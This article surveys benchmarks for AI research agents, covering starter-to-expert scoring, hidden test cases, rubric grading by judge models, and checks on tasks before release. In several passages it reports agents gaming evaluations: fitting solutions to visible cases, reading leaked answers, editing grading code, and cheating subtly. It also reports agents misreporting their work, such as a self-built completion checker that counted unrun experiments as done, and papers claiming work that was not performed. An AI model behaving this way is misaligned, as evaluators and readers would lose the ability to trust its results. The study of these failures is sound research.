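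Agents are now very good at solving problems that someone else has defined. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) tested them on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading specialist up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with web search and code, got 98% of the final answers right for less than $3 per problem on average. Accuracy changed little when agents had no access to the web or background papers. Raju interprets this as evidence that the models have memorized much of the literature, but it could also mean that the problems contained most of what a solver needed. He notes that agents still haven't led any breakthroughs in theoretical physics. One possible reason is that they have difficulty choosing problems, but *TheoPhysEval* can't confirm this because it supplies the problems.

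## Outcomes scored as improvement on a known solution

Many research problems have no known final answer, but progress on them can be measured. For example, nobody knows how accurate a disease forecast could become, but anyone can check which of two forecasting programs was right more often. Designers can turn such a problem into a task by giving the agent a starter solution (working code to improve) and a metric. The agent may use any method, and a program compares the agent's result with those of the starter solution and an expert's solution.

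### Placing the agent between starter and expert

The usual formula is

score = (agent − starter) / (expert − starter).

An agent that improves nothing scores 0, and one that matches the expert scores 1. Suppose the island in the outbreak example has a program that predicts whether each village will have more cases next week. The starter program is right 60% of the time, the expert's program 70% and the agent's 73%. The agent's score is

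(0.73 − 0.60) / (0.70 − 0.60) = 1.3.

The formula also works for error rates and running times, where lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction both change sign. The score has no upper limit, so it can still distinguish between models that outperform the expert.

The score exaggerates small differences when the denominator, the expert's improvement, is small. If the expert's program had been right only 60.5% of the time, an agent at 61% would score 2.0, although it would get only one more prediction in 200 right than the expert. An agent that damaged the program and fell to 55% would score −10.

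Two benchmarks first released in 2024 established this kind of comparison for AI research. *RE-Bench* (2025) has seven machine learning tasks, at which 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution, which is scored as 1. An agent that scores 1 has therefore done better than most of the experts' attempts. MLE-bench takes 75 past contests from Kaggle, a data science competition site, and awards agents medals based on how they would have placed among the human entrants.

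Newer agents can reach medal-level scores in some of those contests within hours. *Pro² Agent* (2026) follows one system through four contests, where it reached that level well before a rival, MARS. In a text-processing contest, the system's first solution was good enough for a silver medal after 6 hours, whereas MARS needed about 12 hours to reach a medal. RE-Bench tasks can need eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs), so few outside groups can afford to repeat the tests.

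### ResearchGym: papers with the main idea removed

That cost was one reason for building *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark that runs on a single GPU. The team started with 1,387 papers that had won distinctions at AI conferences in 2025. A language model extracted details such as the hardware each paper needed, and filters based on those details left 90. The team picked five of these by hand. Their subjects include teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, and matching pictures with captions.

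For each paper, the team kept the data, the evaluation code and the earlier methods used for comparison, and deleted the paper's own method. The strongest earlier method is the starter solution, and the deleted method is the expert solution. The agent also gets a description of the goal and a results table with a blank row for its own method. To check the setup, the team put the deleted method back and confirmed that it scored close to the published results. They also searched the remaining files for hints of the deleted method, blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers, and limited web searches to material from before October 2024.

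GPT-5 had three runs at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the starter in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the 39 subtasks on average. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and giving the best runs another 12 hours and $10 didn't help.

Garikaparthi and colleagues don't use the starter-to-expert formula. They divide the agent's result by the expert's, which can make poor work look good. The table applies both calculations to GPT-5's best results, using one main measure from each task:

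| Task and measure | Starter | Expert | Agent | Agent ÷ expert | Starter-to-expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories (accuracy, %) | 86.75 | 88.01 | 80.42 | 0.91 | −5.0 |
| Reading materials science text (F1, %) | 83.5 | 84.9 | 42.25 | 0.50 | −29.5 |
| Finding the picture for a caption (recall, %) | 69.9 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 | 1.27 | 9.4 |
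| Reinforcement learning (average return) | 3,395 | 4,102 | 1,407 | 0.34 | −2.8 |

In the first row, GPT-5 scored 0.91, but returning the starter unchanged would have scored 0.99, so the agent's changes made the result worse. The starter-to-expert score makes this loss obvious, which 0.91 alone does not. It also exaggerates the loss, because the best earlier methods were already close to the new ones, which makes the denominators tiny. The average of the last column is −5.5, mostly because of one task. Designers who use the formula should publish the raw results next to it and summarize with a median, or limit how far one task can pull the average.

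The time-series task produced the one successful run. GPT-5 had to identify which measurements had led a model to its prediction, and it beat the award-winning paper by a wide margin on the measure in the table. On the task's other main measure it scored 0.525, below the starter's 0.573. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement for this run, which matches the average of a 31% gain on the first measure and an 8% loss on the second. Whether that counts as beating the experts depends on how much each measure matters, and the average weights them equally.

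### Why the agents fell short

To find out whether GPT-5 lacked ideas or couldn't implement them, the team described the core idea of the deleted method to it as a hint, without any code or settings. On the materials task, the agent did much better than before but still finished below the starter. On category learning, it implemented the idea faithfully and got 78.5%, slightly less than its best run without the hint.

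The reinforcement learning result was worse. The expert method trains a second model to generate artificial experience for the learner. GPT-5's plan reflected this method, but its generator never produced any data, and the average return fell to 71. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution held the agent back more than ideas did. There were few hinted runs and results varied widely between runs, so the evidence for this is suggestive at best.

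Poor supervision of experiments wasted a lot of time. In one run, the agent started three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure, and canceled all three jobs after 52 minutes. In another, it checked a stalled job more than 55 times without noticing that the output never changed.

The ideas were also narrow. In more than 20 runs on the category-learning task, the agents gave their methods different names, but every method combined small add-on modules with a penalty for changing the parts of the model that mattered for earlier categories. This happened even though the prompt had strongly encouraged the agents to look for inspiration in the literature. Garikaparthi and colleagues suspect that the starter code often steered the agents toward one approach. Starter code saves the agent from spending its budget on setup, but it also gives the agent an example of a solution. Designers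 could measure this effect by running the same task with starter code that takes different approaches.

Other agents did better on some tasks, though not consistently. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.62 of the expert result. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24, largely because it produced no valid result on three of the five main subtasks.

### REE: agents that usually beat the expert

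*REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026) contains 100 open-ended problems from 23 scientific domains. Each comes from active research, and experts in the field reviewed it. The agent has up to 12 hours to improve a working starter solution. REE then scores the agent's result and an established expert solution on a common scale, under comparable conditions.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. Both passed the experts within two hours on average. The models' best solutions mostly adapted or combined existing methods from the field.

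Two other models won more often than they lost. GLM-5.3 beat the expert on 67 problems and Grok 4.7 on 61, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). Agents could use development data while they worked, but they were scored on separate hidden cases. Claude won 72 problems by more than five points, so narrow wins don't explain its high total. But each model had only one run per problem, so Claude's five-problem lead over GPT-6.1 Sol could easily change if the runs were repeated.

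ResearchGym's one success in 15 and REE's 86% come from different problems, models and budgets, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) is a closer comparison because it also deletes a paper's contribution from the published code. Its 48 computer science tasks range from databases to robotics, and Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs. Agents have clearly become much better at this kind of work, though some of the rise may come from easier problems.

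Results also depend heavily on what counts as a win, as the same model's 58% on one benchmark and 86% on another show. In FrontierCS 2, most runs that beat the expert's combined score still failed because they fell short on some individual metric or workload. GPT-5's successful run in ResearchGym would also have failed by that standard.

### Tuning to the visible score

An agent that can see its score will try to raise it, and it might do so without improving the solution, by fitting its program to quirks of the cases it can see. In the forecasting example, it could find that three villages always report late and write a special rule for each, which would help only on those villages.

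Hidden test cases are the standard defense against solutions fitted to the visible cases, and they can change the results considerably. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, scores agents on cases they don't see during development. This changed the scores, and also the ranking of the models when one of them had fitted its solution to the visible cases. Telling agents to validate their work made them hold back some changes but didn't improve their hidden scores, so a benchmark needs hidden cases even if its brief includes such a warning.

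In ResearchGym, agents can run the grader as often as they like. This helps them find bugs, but it also lets them try many versions and keep the luckiest. On the time-series measure in the table, the starter's results had a standard deviation of 0.013, almost as large as the 0.015 gap between starter and expert. If reruns vary that much and follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs of the *unchanged* starter would average about 0.468, higher than the expert's 0.463. GPT-5's result of 0.589 is too high for luck of this kind to explain, but a smaller win on that measure would be weak evidence of a better method.

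Choosing among several attempts is legitimate if the choice uses only development data. In OWE-Bench, submitting the attempt with the best development score gave about half the gain of picking the best of eight attempts by hidden score.

Hidden test cases can become useless if their data leaks. An agent might find the test answers in a neighboring folder and train on them, or read the logs of an earlier run, as some agents did in ARIA's invented worlds. It might also edit the grading code or write the desired numbers straight into the output. Garikaparthi and colleagues had a second agent search each run's logs and file changes for cheating, and tested this auditor by planting known forms of it. They saw signs of subtle cheating in Claude Code's runs. Benchmark designers can prevent most of these problems without relying on an auditor if they rerun the final program from scratch, as PaperBenchX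 does, on test data the agent never had access to.

A metric can also reward bad work without any cheating. If a scheduling program earns points for speed, the easiest way to raise its score is to return a poor schedule quickly. *Epi* (2026) explains that FrontierOR, a set of planning and logistics tasks, gives points for speed only if the solution is within 1% of the reference value. In a combined score, a high score on one part can hide failure on another, so *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) split a neuroscience task into three after the first runs.

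### Noise and weak experts

Even a valid score can mislead if a few tasks dominate the average. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents tried to improve published baselines on 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average gain, 10.4%, but gains of 64.4%, 46.4% and 14.7% on three benchmarks accounted for about 60% of the total. On the other 17, the average gain was just under 5%.

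Counting wins avoids this problem but treats tiny differences as wins or losses. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares agents with strong human-built systems on six tasks in AI development, and at least one agent won on five of them. On the sixth, further training of an existing model, Opus 5.5 scored 0.533 against the human system's 0.539. A win count would record this as a loss, although statistical tests found no reliable difference. Repeated runs are the best remedy. Designers who can't repeat every run can at least run the starter and expert solutions several times and treat any difference smaller than the variation between those runs as a tie.

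The expert solution also needs scrutiny, because an agent can beat a weak one without doing anything impressive. A published method may be old, or its developers may have spent little time tuning it. They may also have designed it to work on many problems, while the agent has 12 hours to specialize in one. If the expert's score is copied from a paper, different data or hardware could account for the agent's advantage. Rerunning the expert solution on the same hidden cases and with the same computing limits removes those differences, but the method may still be outdated.

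Known solutions are probably stronger in some fields than in others. *NatureBench* (2026) asked ten agents to match the published results of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The agents' combined success rate ranged from 60.0% in relational reasoning to 17.9% in biomedical modeling, and the ten agents did poorly in much the same fields. Those fields may have better published methods, or their problems may suit agents less. In either case, the overall success rate depends on the mix of fields, so designers should report results for each field separately.

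### Is this research or only optimization?

Critics can object that an agent can raise its score without finding anything out. It could improve the island's forecasts by averaging five existing models and never notice that the clinic had changed its testing. Noticing that change was the main difficulty in the original outbreak task. Someone else has also chosen the problem in advance, as in tasks with exact answers.

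Much applied research, however, does aim to improve on a known solution. Engineers want a faster algorithm, and a health office may want a better forecast whether or not it comes with a new theory. *Scientist World* (2026), which converts papers into tasks where an agent has to improve a score, found 8,987 suitable papers in 18 categories. That is a large supply, but the count doesn't measure what share of science the papers represent.

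Improving a solution can also require investigation, since the agent has to work out why the starter fails. OWE-Bench found that agents often named the relevant method before they had searched for it, and that the hard part was adapting it to the problem. REE's winning solutions also adapted known methods. This is a valuable skill that human researchers use constantly, but it is different from choosing a promising question or recognizing a dead end. An agent could therefore do very well on REE and still fail in the ways that Kirgis and colleagues observed when they gave agents a question and no score to improve.

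Designers can reward understanding more by changing the conditions between development and scoring. They could score the forecasting program on a second island, where the clinic never changed its testing. An agent that worked out how testing affects the case counts could allow for the difference, whereas one that only fitted the first island's records would probably do worse. The designers would still need a metric that everyone accepts, and none exists for the open scientific questions in *Into the Unknown* (2026).

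## Outcomes with no reference answer: rubrics and judge models

A question such as how the island should prepare for the next outbreak has no reference answer or agreed metric, but designers can still grade the replies if they narrow the question first. They choose a direction to pursue, list the conditions any good result must meet, and turn each condition into a yes-or-no question for a judge.

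For the island, the direction might be to find out whether testing a random sample of residents every week would reveal an outbreak sooner than waiting for patients to visit the clinic. The rubric could include these items:

- Does the report compare the two plans on the same simulated outbreaks, with the same number of tests?
- Does it give the difference in days, with a range across at least 20 outbreaks?
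- Does it include a case in which most infected people have no symptoms?
- Does every number in the report match a saved output of the code?

Nobody needs to know in advance which plan is better, and a report could pass even if it finds that weekly sampling doesn't help. But the rubric items only set minimum conditions, so a dull report and a brilliant one could both pass.

Some rubrics give points for partial progress, like the ten-point rubrics in the science benchmark FrontierScience. Yes-or-no items leave less to the judge's discretion. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, compared three judge models with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 items. All three matched the labels better on a two-level scale than on a three-level one, though some of that improvement is automatic because two levels leave less room to disagree.

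### Fifteen directions from working scientists

*Into the Unknown* applies this approach to real research. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers, nearly all their own. Each follow-up had to be unpublished, as far as the scientist knew, and worth publishing if done well. One is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to improve SNAP, a model of the forces between metal atoms, by replacing its hand-designed description of each atom's surroundings with a learned one. About half of the follow-ups are exploratory and have no single number to maximize.

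The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, and a task specification with seven parts:

- the direction, with the background needed to pursue it
- what has to stay fixed so that the results are comparable with the original paper
- what the agent may design for itself
- the conditions for success
- the files to deliver
- rules of conduct, such as tracing every number in the paper to a log
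- the computing resources and operating limits

The agent then runs experiments and writes a follow-up paper. It can search the web and has no time limit, and the harness restarts it up to five times if it stops before it finishes. The specification includes every condition in the rubrics, so an agent could check its paper against all of them.

To build the rubrics, the team asked each scientist for a research direction and the criteria a successful paper would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 expanded the replies into drafts, and the scientists made 112 edits to the specifications and rubrics. One draft required an improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The revised version requires the new method to match the older methods' final error on at least four of the five, using at most half as many measurements on each. Another draft item named a software setting, "bzeroflag=1". The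 scientist replaced it with the underlying physical requirement that an isolated atom have zero energy, which a judge can apply to any software.

One of the scientist's edits probably made an item harder to mark. The item asked whether the paper reads like a journal-quality contribution, and the edit added a question about whether the figures are readable. A paper could pass one part and fail the other, and the first part is a matter of taste. When Peng, Qi and colleagues built a test for judge models (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, 2026), they removed items that combined several conditions or depended on preference, because human annotators couldn't label them reproducibly.

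Peer review would avoid the work of writing rubrics, but reviewers disagree and, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

### Three checks and no passes

The judge checks each submission for integrity (the paper is honest about what the agent did), completeness (the required files are there and adequate), and sufficiency (the work meets the scientist's conditions for success). Under strict marking, a paper passes a check only if it satisfies every item. *Into the Unknown* also reports how many papers satisfy at least 90% of the items.

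The judge is GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that can open the submitted files. It marks each submission four times, and an item passes if at least three of the four verdicts are positive.

None of the 135 submissions, 15 from each of nine agents, passed all three checks, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one was both honest and complete. The last four columns of the table give the number of papers out of 15:

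| Agent's model | Integrity items passed | Direction-specific items passed | Integrity, all items | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 54–65% | 44–67% | 0 | 0 | 0–1 | 0 |

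The direction-specific items cover both completeness and sufficiency.

### How 84% of the items becomes none of the papers

Small failure rates compound across a long rubric, as they do across a chain of steps. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalyzed all 540 judgments from the benchmark. Their counts work out at about 18 integrity items and 61 direction-specific items per submission. If GPT-6 Astra passed each item independently at its average rate, its chance of passing all of them would be

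0.978¹⁸ ≈ 0.67 for integrity, and

0.836⁶¹ ≈ 0.00002 for the direction-specific items.

The first estimate is close to the actual result, 11 papers out of 15 (73%). The second means that an agent could satisfy five items out of six and still have almost no chance of a perfect paper. For half of its papers to pass, it would have to satisfy about 99% of the direction-specific items. The estimate is rough because failures tend to cluster in the same papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula predicts that 12% of papers would pass on integrity, but 40% actually did.

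The zero could mean that the agents failed at research. The scientists described these conditions as necessary, and a reader who finds one false claim in a paper has reason to doubt the rest. The agents also had the complete list of conditions and no time limit.

On the other reading, the zero mostly reflects inadequate files or records. The judge found this problem in 128 submissions, such as a missing log or a missing plan that the agent should have saved before running its evaluation. It found unmet scientific targets in only 83. All the submissions came from agents, so the results can't show how many papers by human scientists would pass the same rubrics.

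The separate checks help decide between these readings. Missing files count against completeness but not sufficiency, yet no paper met every condition for success. Even at the 90% threshold, GPT-6 Astra's papers were sufficient on only four of the 15 problems. Missing files therefore can't explain the whole shortfall, but the result of zero exaggerates it and hides large differences between agents. Designers could reduce this effect by requiring every paper to satisfy a few essential items and setting a threshold for the rest.

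### How the agents fell short

To find out why, the team read the logs of 64 randomly chosen runs. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognized that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then built a completion checker from the program's list of runs instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete although four planned experiments had never started. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed a target for data efficiency and did worse than the older method on all three additional materials, but it wrote the paper anyway. The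 agent had stopped pursuing an objective that the specification required, even though a negative result can be good science in other cases.

The audit report gives a total of 105 submissions, but the main results have 135. Seven agents with 15 papers each would make 105, and the list of tested models in the paper's description of the experiment omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the team probably wrote the audit passage before adding those two. However, the passage describes the sample as covering all nine agents. It is unclear how well the audit represents the two strongest models.

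Longer runs didn't produce better papers. When the team compared different agents on the same problem, longer runs tended to pass fewer items. Somers' *D*, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when longer runs tend to score lower, was −0.32 for the direction-specific items. But the slowest agents were also among the weakest. Across runs by the same agent on different problems, *D* was −0.06, too close to zero to indicate any relationship. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same for integrity. Submissions that passed took a median of 2.3 hours and those that failed took 9.2, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the agent and the problem.

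None of this shows that a time limit would be harmless, because the agents chose when to stop. An agent that checks its work too leniently will stop early no matter how much time it has.

### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

Of the 114 submissions with integrity failures, only two presented hard-coded values as computed results. More often, the paper didn't match the code (90 submissions), the reported numbers contradicted the evidence (85), or the paper claimed work that the agent hadn't completed (68). Typically, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

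Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers to their sources. Human annotators labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, some of them settings rather than results, without seeing the verdicts of the team's checking program. Among the results that the files didn't support, the team estimates that about four in five were real values attached to the wrong thing. One paper gave a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only matching value in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds.

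A misplaced number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one, but searching the agent's files for it won't expose the error, because the number is there. In the labeled samples, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of unsupported results. The team's program also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files, and tests whether nearby wrong values would match equally well. The annotators judged 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to be traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were traceable too, so the lack of a certification doesn't show that a number is false.

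*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents misreport results under pressure to finish a task, cites a benchmark in which 80% of agents' results were fabricated or invalid. Because that figure combines the two categories, readers can't tell how many results were fabricated.

A judge that reads only the paper will miss most of these faults. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes an experiment called ResearchArena, in which automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts and rated the best agent's papers as equal to the average human submission to an AI conference. Reviews that also examined the underlying files showed that this result was too optimistic. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that produced 166 papers automatically, and its reviewers therefore check each manuscript against its code, logs and raw output for eight kinds of integrity failure.

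### Rubrics built around a hidden paper

Writing the conditions that an answer to an open question must meet requires a scientist who has thought about the question. It is easier to start from a published paper, hide it from the agent and turn its results into a rubric. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) does this for 40 tasks in ten fields. The agent gets a research question, related literature and the raw data, and has to produce a report. Experts based each rubric item on a specific result or figure in the hidden paper and gave each item a weight. A score of 50 out of 100 means the report matches the paper, and a higher score means the report's evidence is stronger than the paper's.

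The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5. The best model in the benchmark's own simple harness, Opus 4.7, averaged 20.7. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones are now available. In a task on testing quantum computers, the highest-scoring agent got 27.45. It correctly found that accuracy fell as the circuits got deeper, which earned it 47 of 50 points on one item. It lost most of the other points because it left out the hidden paper's further checks and error model.

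*TruthInsightBench* (2026) argues that rubrics of this kind leave little room to credit a well-supported finding that is not in the source paper. Suppose the hidden paper on the island's outbreak concluded that the clinic had missed 70% of infections, but an agent instead showed that one village reports its cases a week late. That finding could be correct and useful, but it would earn no points because no rubric item covers it.

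*ResearchClawBench* acknowledges this danger and treats the hidden paper as a standard of comparison in scoring rather than the only correct answer. But the items still come from that paper's results. The most common type of error is a mismatch in experimental design, where the agent's procedure, baseline or validation differed from the paper's. Some of these differences are surely mistakes, but others may be legitimate choices, and the label doesn't distinguish them.

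### Rubrics on the quality of evidence

*TruthInsightBench* tries to remove the fixed answer. Its 40 tasks also come from published studies, but the agent gets only a neutral goal and the data, and decides for itself what to claim. A judge model then marks every claim on 29 items about how well the agent supported it. Each item earns full, half or no credit. Four agents, all using the same mid-level model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, averaged between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, with no reliable difference between them. They earned very different shares of the points for different qualities:

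| Quality of the claim | Points | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence can be traced and checked | 45 | 78–81% |
| It survives changes in the data or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls rule out other explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| It holds on independent data | 10 | under 1% |
| It adds to earlier knowledge | 10 | 83–87% |
| A future test could overturn it | 5 | 29–33% |

In one chemistry task, the data contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect, but the method used to fill the gaps between measurements can also create spikes. To find out which explanation is right, an agent has to run controls that fill the gaps with other methods. The four agents scored between 51 and 60 on this task, and across the benchmark they rarely ran such controls.

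This approach has its own weaknesses. Almost half of the points for a claim are for traceable evidence, so an agent can get a respectable score by documenting a claim it never seriously tested. Some tasks supply only one block of data, so the agent has no natural way to earn the points for independent data. An agent can also gain up to ten bonus points for matching the hidden paper's main findings, so the paper still has a small influence on the score. The results depend on one judge model that nobody has yet calibrated against human experts.

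The scores of 60 here and 21.5 on *ResearchClawBench* are on different scales, so they don't show that agents are better at open discovery than at matching a paper. A rubric based on a hidden paper can test whether an agent finds a particular important result. An evidence rubric is fairer to unexpected findings, but it can't guarantee such a test because an agent may choose to claim something easy. *Into the Unknown* falls between the two because it fixes the question and the standard of proof but leaves the answer open. Its tasks are also harder to produce, since each one needs a scientist willing to give away an unpublished idea.

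### How far judge models agree with experts

A judge such as PRL-Bench's has reference answers to compare with, whereas a judge on an open question has only the rubric and the files. The team behind *Into the Unknown* tested theirs by giving the scientists anonymous papers from three agents, written in response to their own directions. The team then split the scientists' comments into separate points and compared them with the rubric and the judge's verdicts:

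| What the scientists assessed | Points they made | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the direction's goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The perfect result in the first row is encouraging, but none of the benchmark's papers met the full standard, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the judge would recognize a paper that did.

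The last row shows a case where yes-or-no items fail. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier research without explaining how that research motivated the new method. The judge had rated the paper's engagement with the literature as substantive, with high confidence, because it found comparisons with earlier methods, but it had not confirmed that the discussion served any purpose.

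Agreement between judge models and people can be very high on concrete items. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge matched human verdicts on about 96% of 941 decisions. Agreement on overall merit is much lower, even among people. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. Soundness was the hardest quality to agree on, and the only one where the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly found that a judge model agreed with experts on individual experiment plans about as well as the experts agreed with each other. So even a judge model that is as good as a second expert can leave a lot of uncertainty about whether a particular idea is good.

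### When judges go wrong

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 yes-or-no items with human labels. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied items, so a judge that passed everything would score 50%. The best scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on the logs of coding agents, both close to human annotators' scores. The logs were about seven times as long as the reports, and the evidence for one item could be scattered throughout them.

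The judges' main mistakes were accepting work that met only part of a requirement and adding requirements that weren't in the item. In one simplified example, an assistant was supposed to keep both a password and its own instructions secret. It refused to reveal the password but quoted the instructions to explain why. The judge passed the assistant on the item about the instructions because it had refused to reveal the password.

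A judge's strictness depends on the task as well as the model. GPT-5.4 tended to be strict with coding logs and lenient with research reports. Changing the judge can change the results considerably. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark 30 of the submissions to *Into the Unknown*, 12 passed the integrity check, compared with six under GPT-6 Astra. The two judges also ran in different harnesses, so the difference may not be due entirely to the models.

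Judges may also favor text from their own model family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists this among their known biases, along with sensitivity to the order of competing answers. Favoritism is a concern in *Into the Unknown*, where GPT-6 Astra is both the judge and the top scorer. But the Claude judge also rated OpenAI's agents the most honest by a wide margin, so this bias is unlikely to explain their lead on integrity. Order isn't a concern here because the judge marks each submission separately.

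Repeated judging removes only random mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting couldn't correct an error that a judge made every time, and that most of the gain from voting came within three to five votes. Marking one item per call also helped. On coding logs, every model they tried did worse when it marked four or five items at once, often by more than ten percentage points.

A judge can also mark individual rubric items consistently and still give the same paper different overall grades. *Into the Unknown* had two judges each mark the same 52 submitted papers four times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict all four times on 95% of direction-specific items, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 90%. Yet Claude gave only 58% of the papers the same overall grade all four times, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra, because the items on which Claude's verdict changed were more often ones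 that decided whether a paper passed.

Judge models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewording rubrics for clarity, without using human labels, increased judge models' agreement with each other but not with people. Designers need at least some human verdicts to know whether a revision has helped.

Using several different models as judges may correct some errors. Peng and colleagues found that only 16% to 21% of mistakes overlapped on average among three leading judges. But a panel is less useful for finding problems that no rubric item mentions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The best AI reviewer outscored the top-rated human on each paper, on a combined measure of correctness, importance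 and evidence. But pairs of AI reviewers raised the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. The AI reviewers also tended to lack knowledge of a subfield's methods, lose track of material spread over several files and exaggerate minor issues.

Strict marking magnifies any remaining errors, as a long list of program tests does. With 79 items per submission, a judge that wrongly failed 1% of satisfied items at random would reject more than half of all flawless papers. Experts can correct much of this with modest effort by rechecking papers that failed on only one or two items, because one or two mistakes by the judge could have caused the failure.

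## Checking the task before it is released

Markers compare an agent's work with what the task's authors wrote down. If the authors made a mistake, an agent that solves the problem correctly loses points. Authors have trouble finding their own mistakes, so other people, and then models, should attempt the task before it is released.

### Five checks, in order

The order matters because a change to the brief can change the answer, and a change to the answer means testing the marker again.

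An expert who had no part in writing the task should first solve it using only the brief and the files and tools that an agent will have. For the outbreak task, this could be an epidemiologist who hasn't seen the simulation. The expert should record every assumption and the hours spent.

A second expert then derives the answer with a different method, because two people who use the same method can make the same mistake. If the first expert worked from the early growth in cases, the second might compare the records with simulated outbreaks. The authors already know that the clinic recorded 30% of infections, but if a sound second method gives 35%, the records may not contain enough information to determine the answer within three percentage points. The authors would then have to widen the tolerance or supply more data.

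Next, someone tries to earn the marks without doing the work. They might search the agent's folder for the simulation's settings, or ask a model for the answer without giving it the records. If the model guesses 30% because clinics often miss most infections, the authors should simulate an outbreak with a less typical share.

Published papers can also contain shortcuts. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a research-level problem in it that no model had solved before. According to *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a post by Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint. Finding it was good research, but it made the problem easier than intended.

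In the fourth check, strong models attempt the task several times, and a person examines every answer that differs from the key. A differing answer from only one model is weak evidence against the key. If models from several developers give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may well be wrong, although the models could also have misread the task in the same way.

Finally, the task designers test the marker on answers they have already graded themselves. In the outbreak task, it should accept 0.30, 30% and "30 percent". It should reject an empty file, 25% (the result of overlooking the change in testing) and 70% (the share of infections that the clinic missed). A task with a rubric needs sample reports of different quality, including one that is well written but wrong.

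### The FrontierMath audit

Many errors can survive expert review. Mathematicians wrote and vetted all 350 problems in the original FrontierMath. Tiers 1 to 3 had 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 had 50 research-level problems. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or a formula, and a program compares the result with the answer key.

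All but 12 of the FrontierMath problems are private. OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share them. Few outsiders can therefore check the problems for errors.

Epoch AI's early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were low. At the benchmark's release, the team estimated that 7% of problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer key or a faulty marking program. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the team knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

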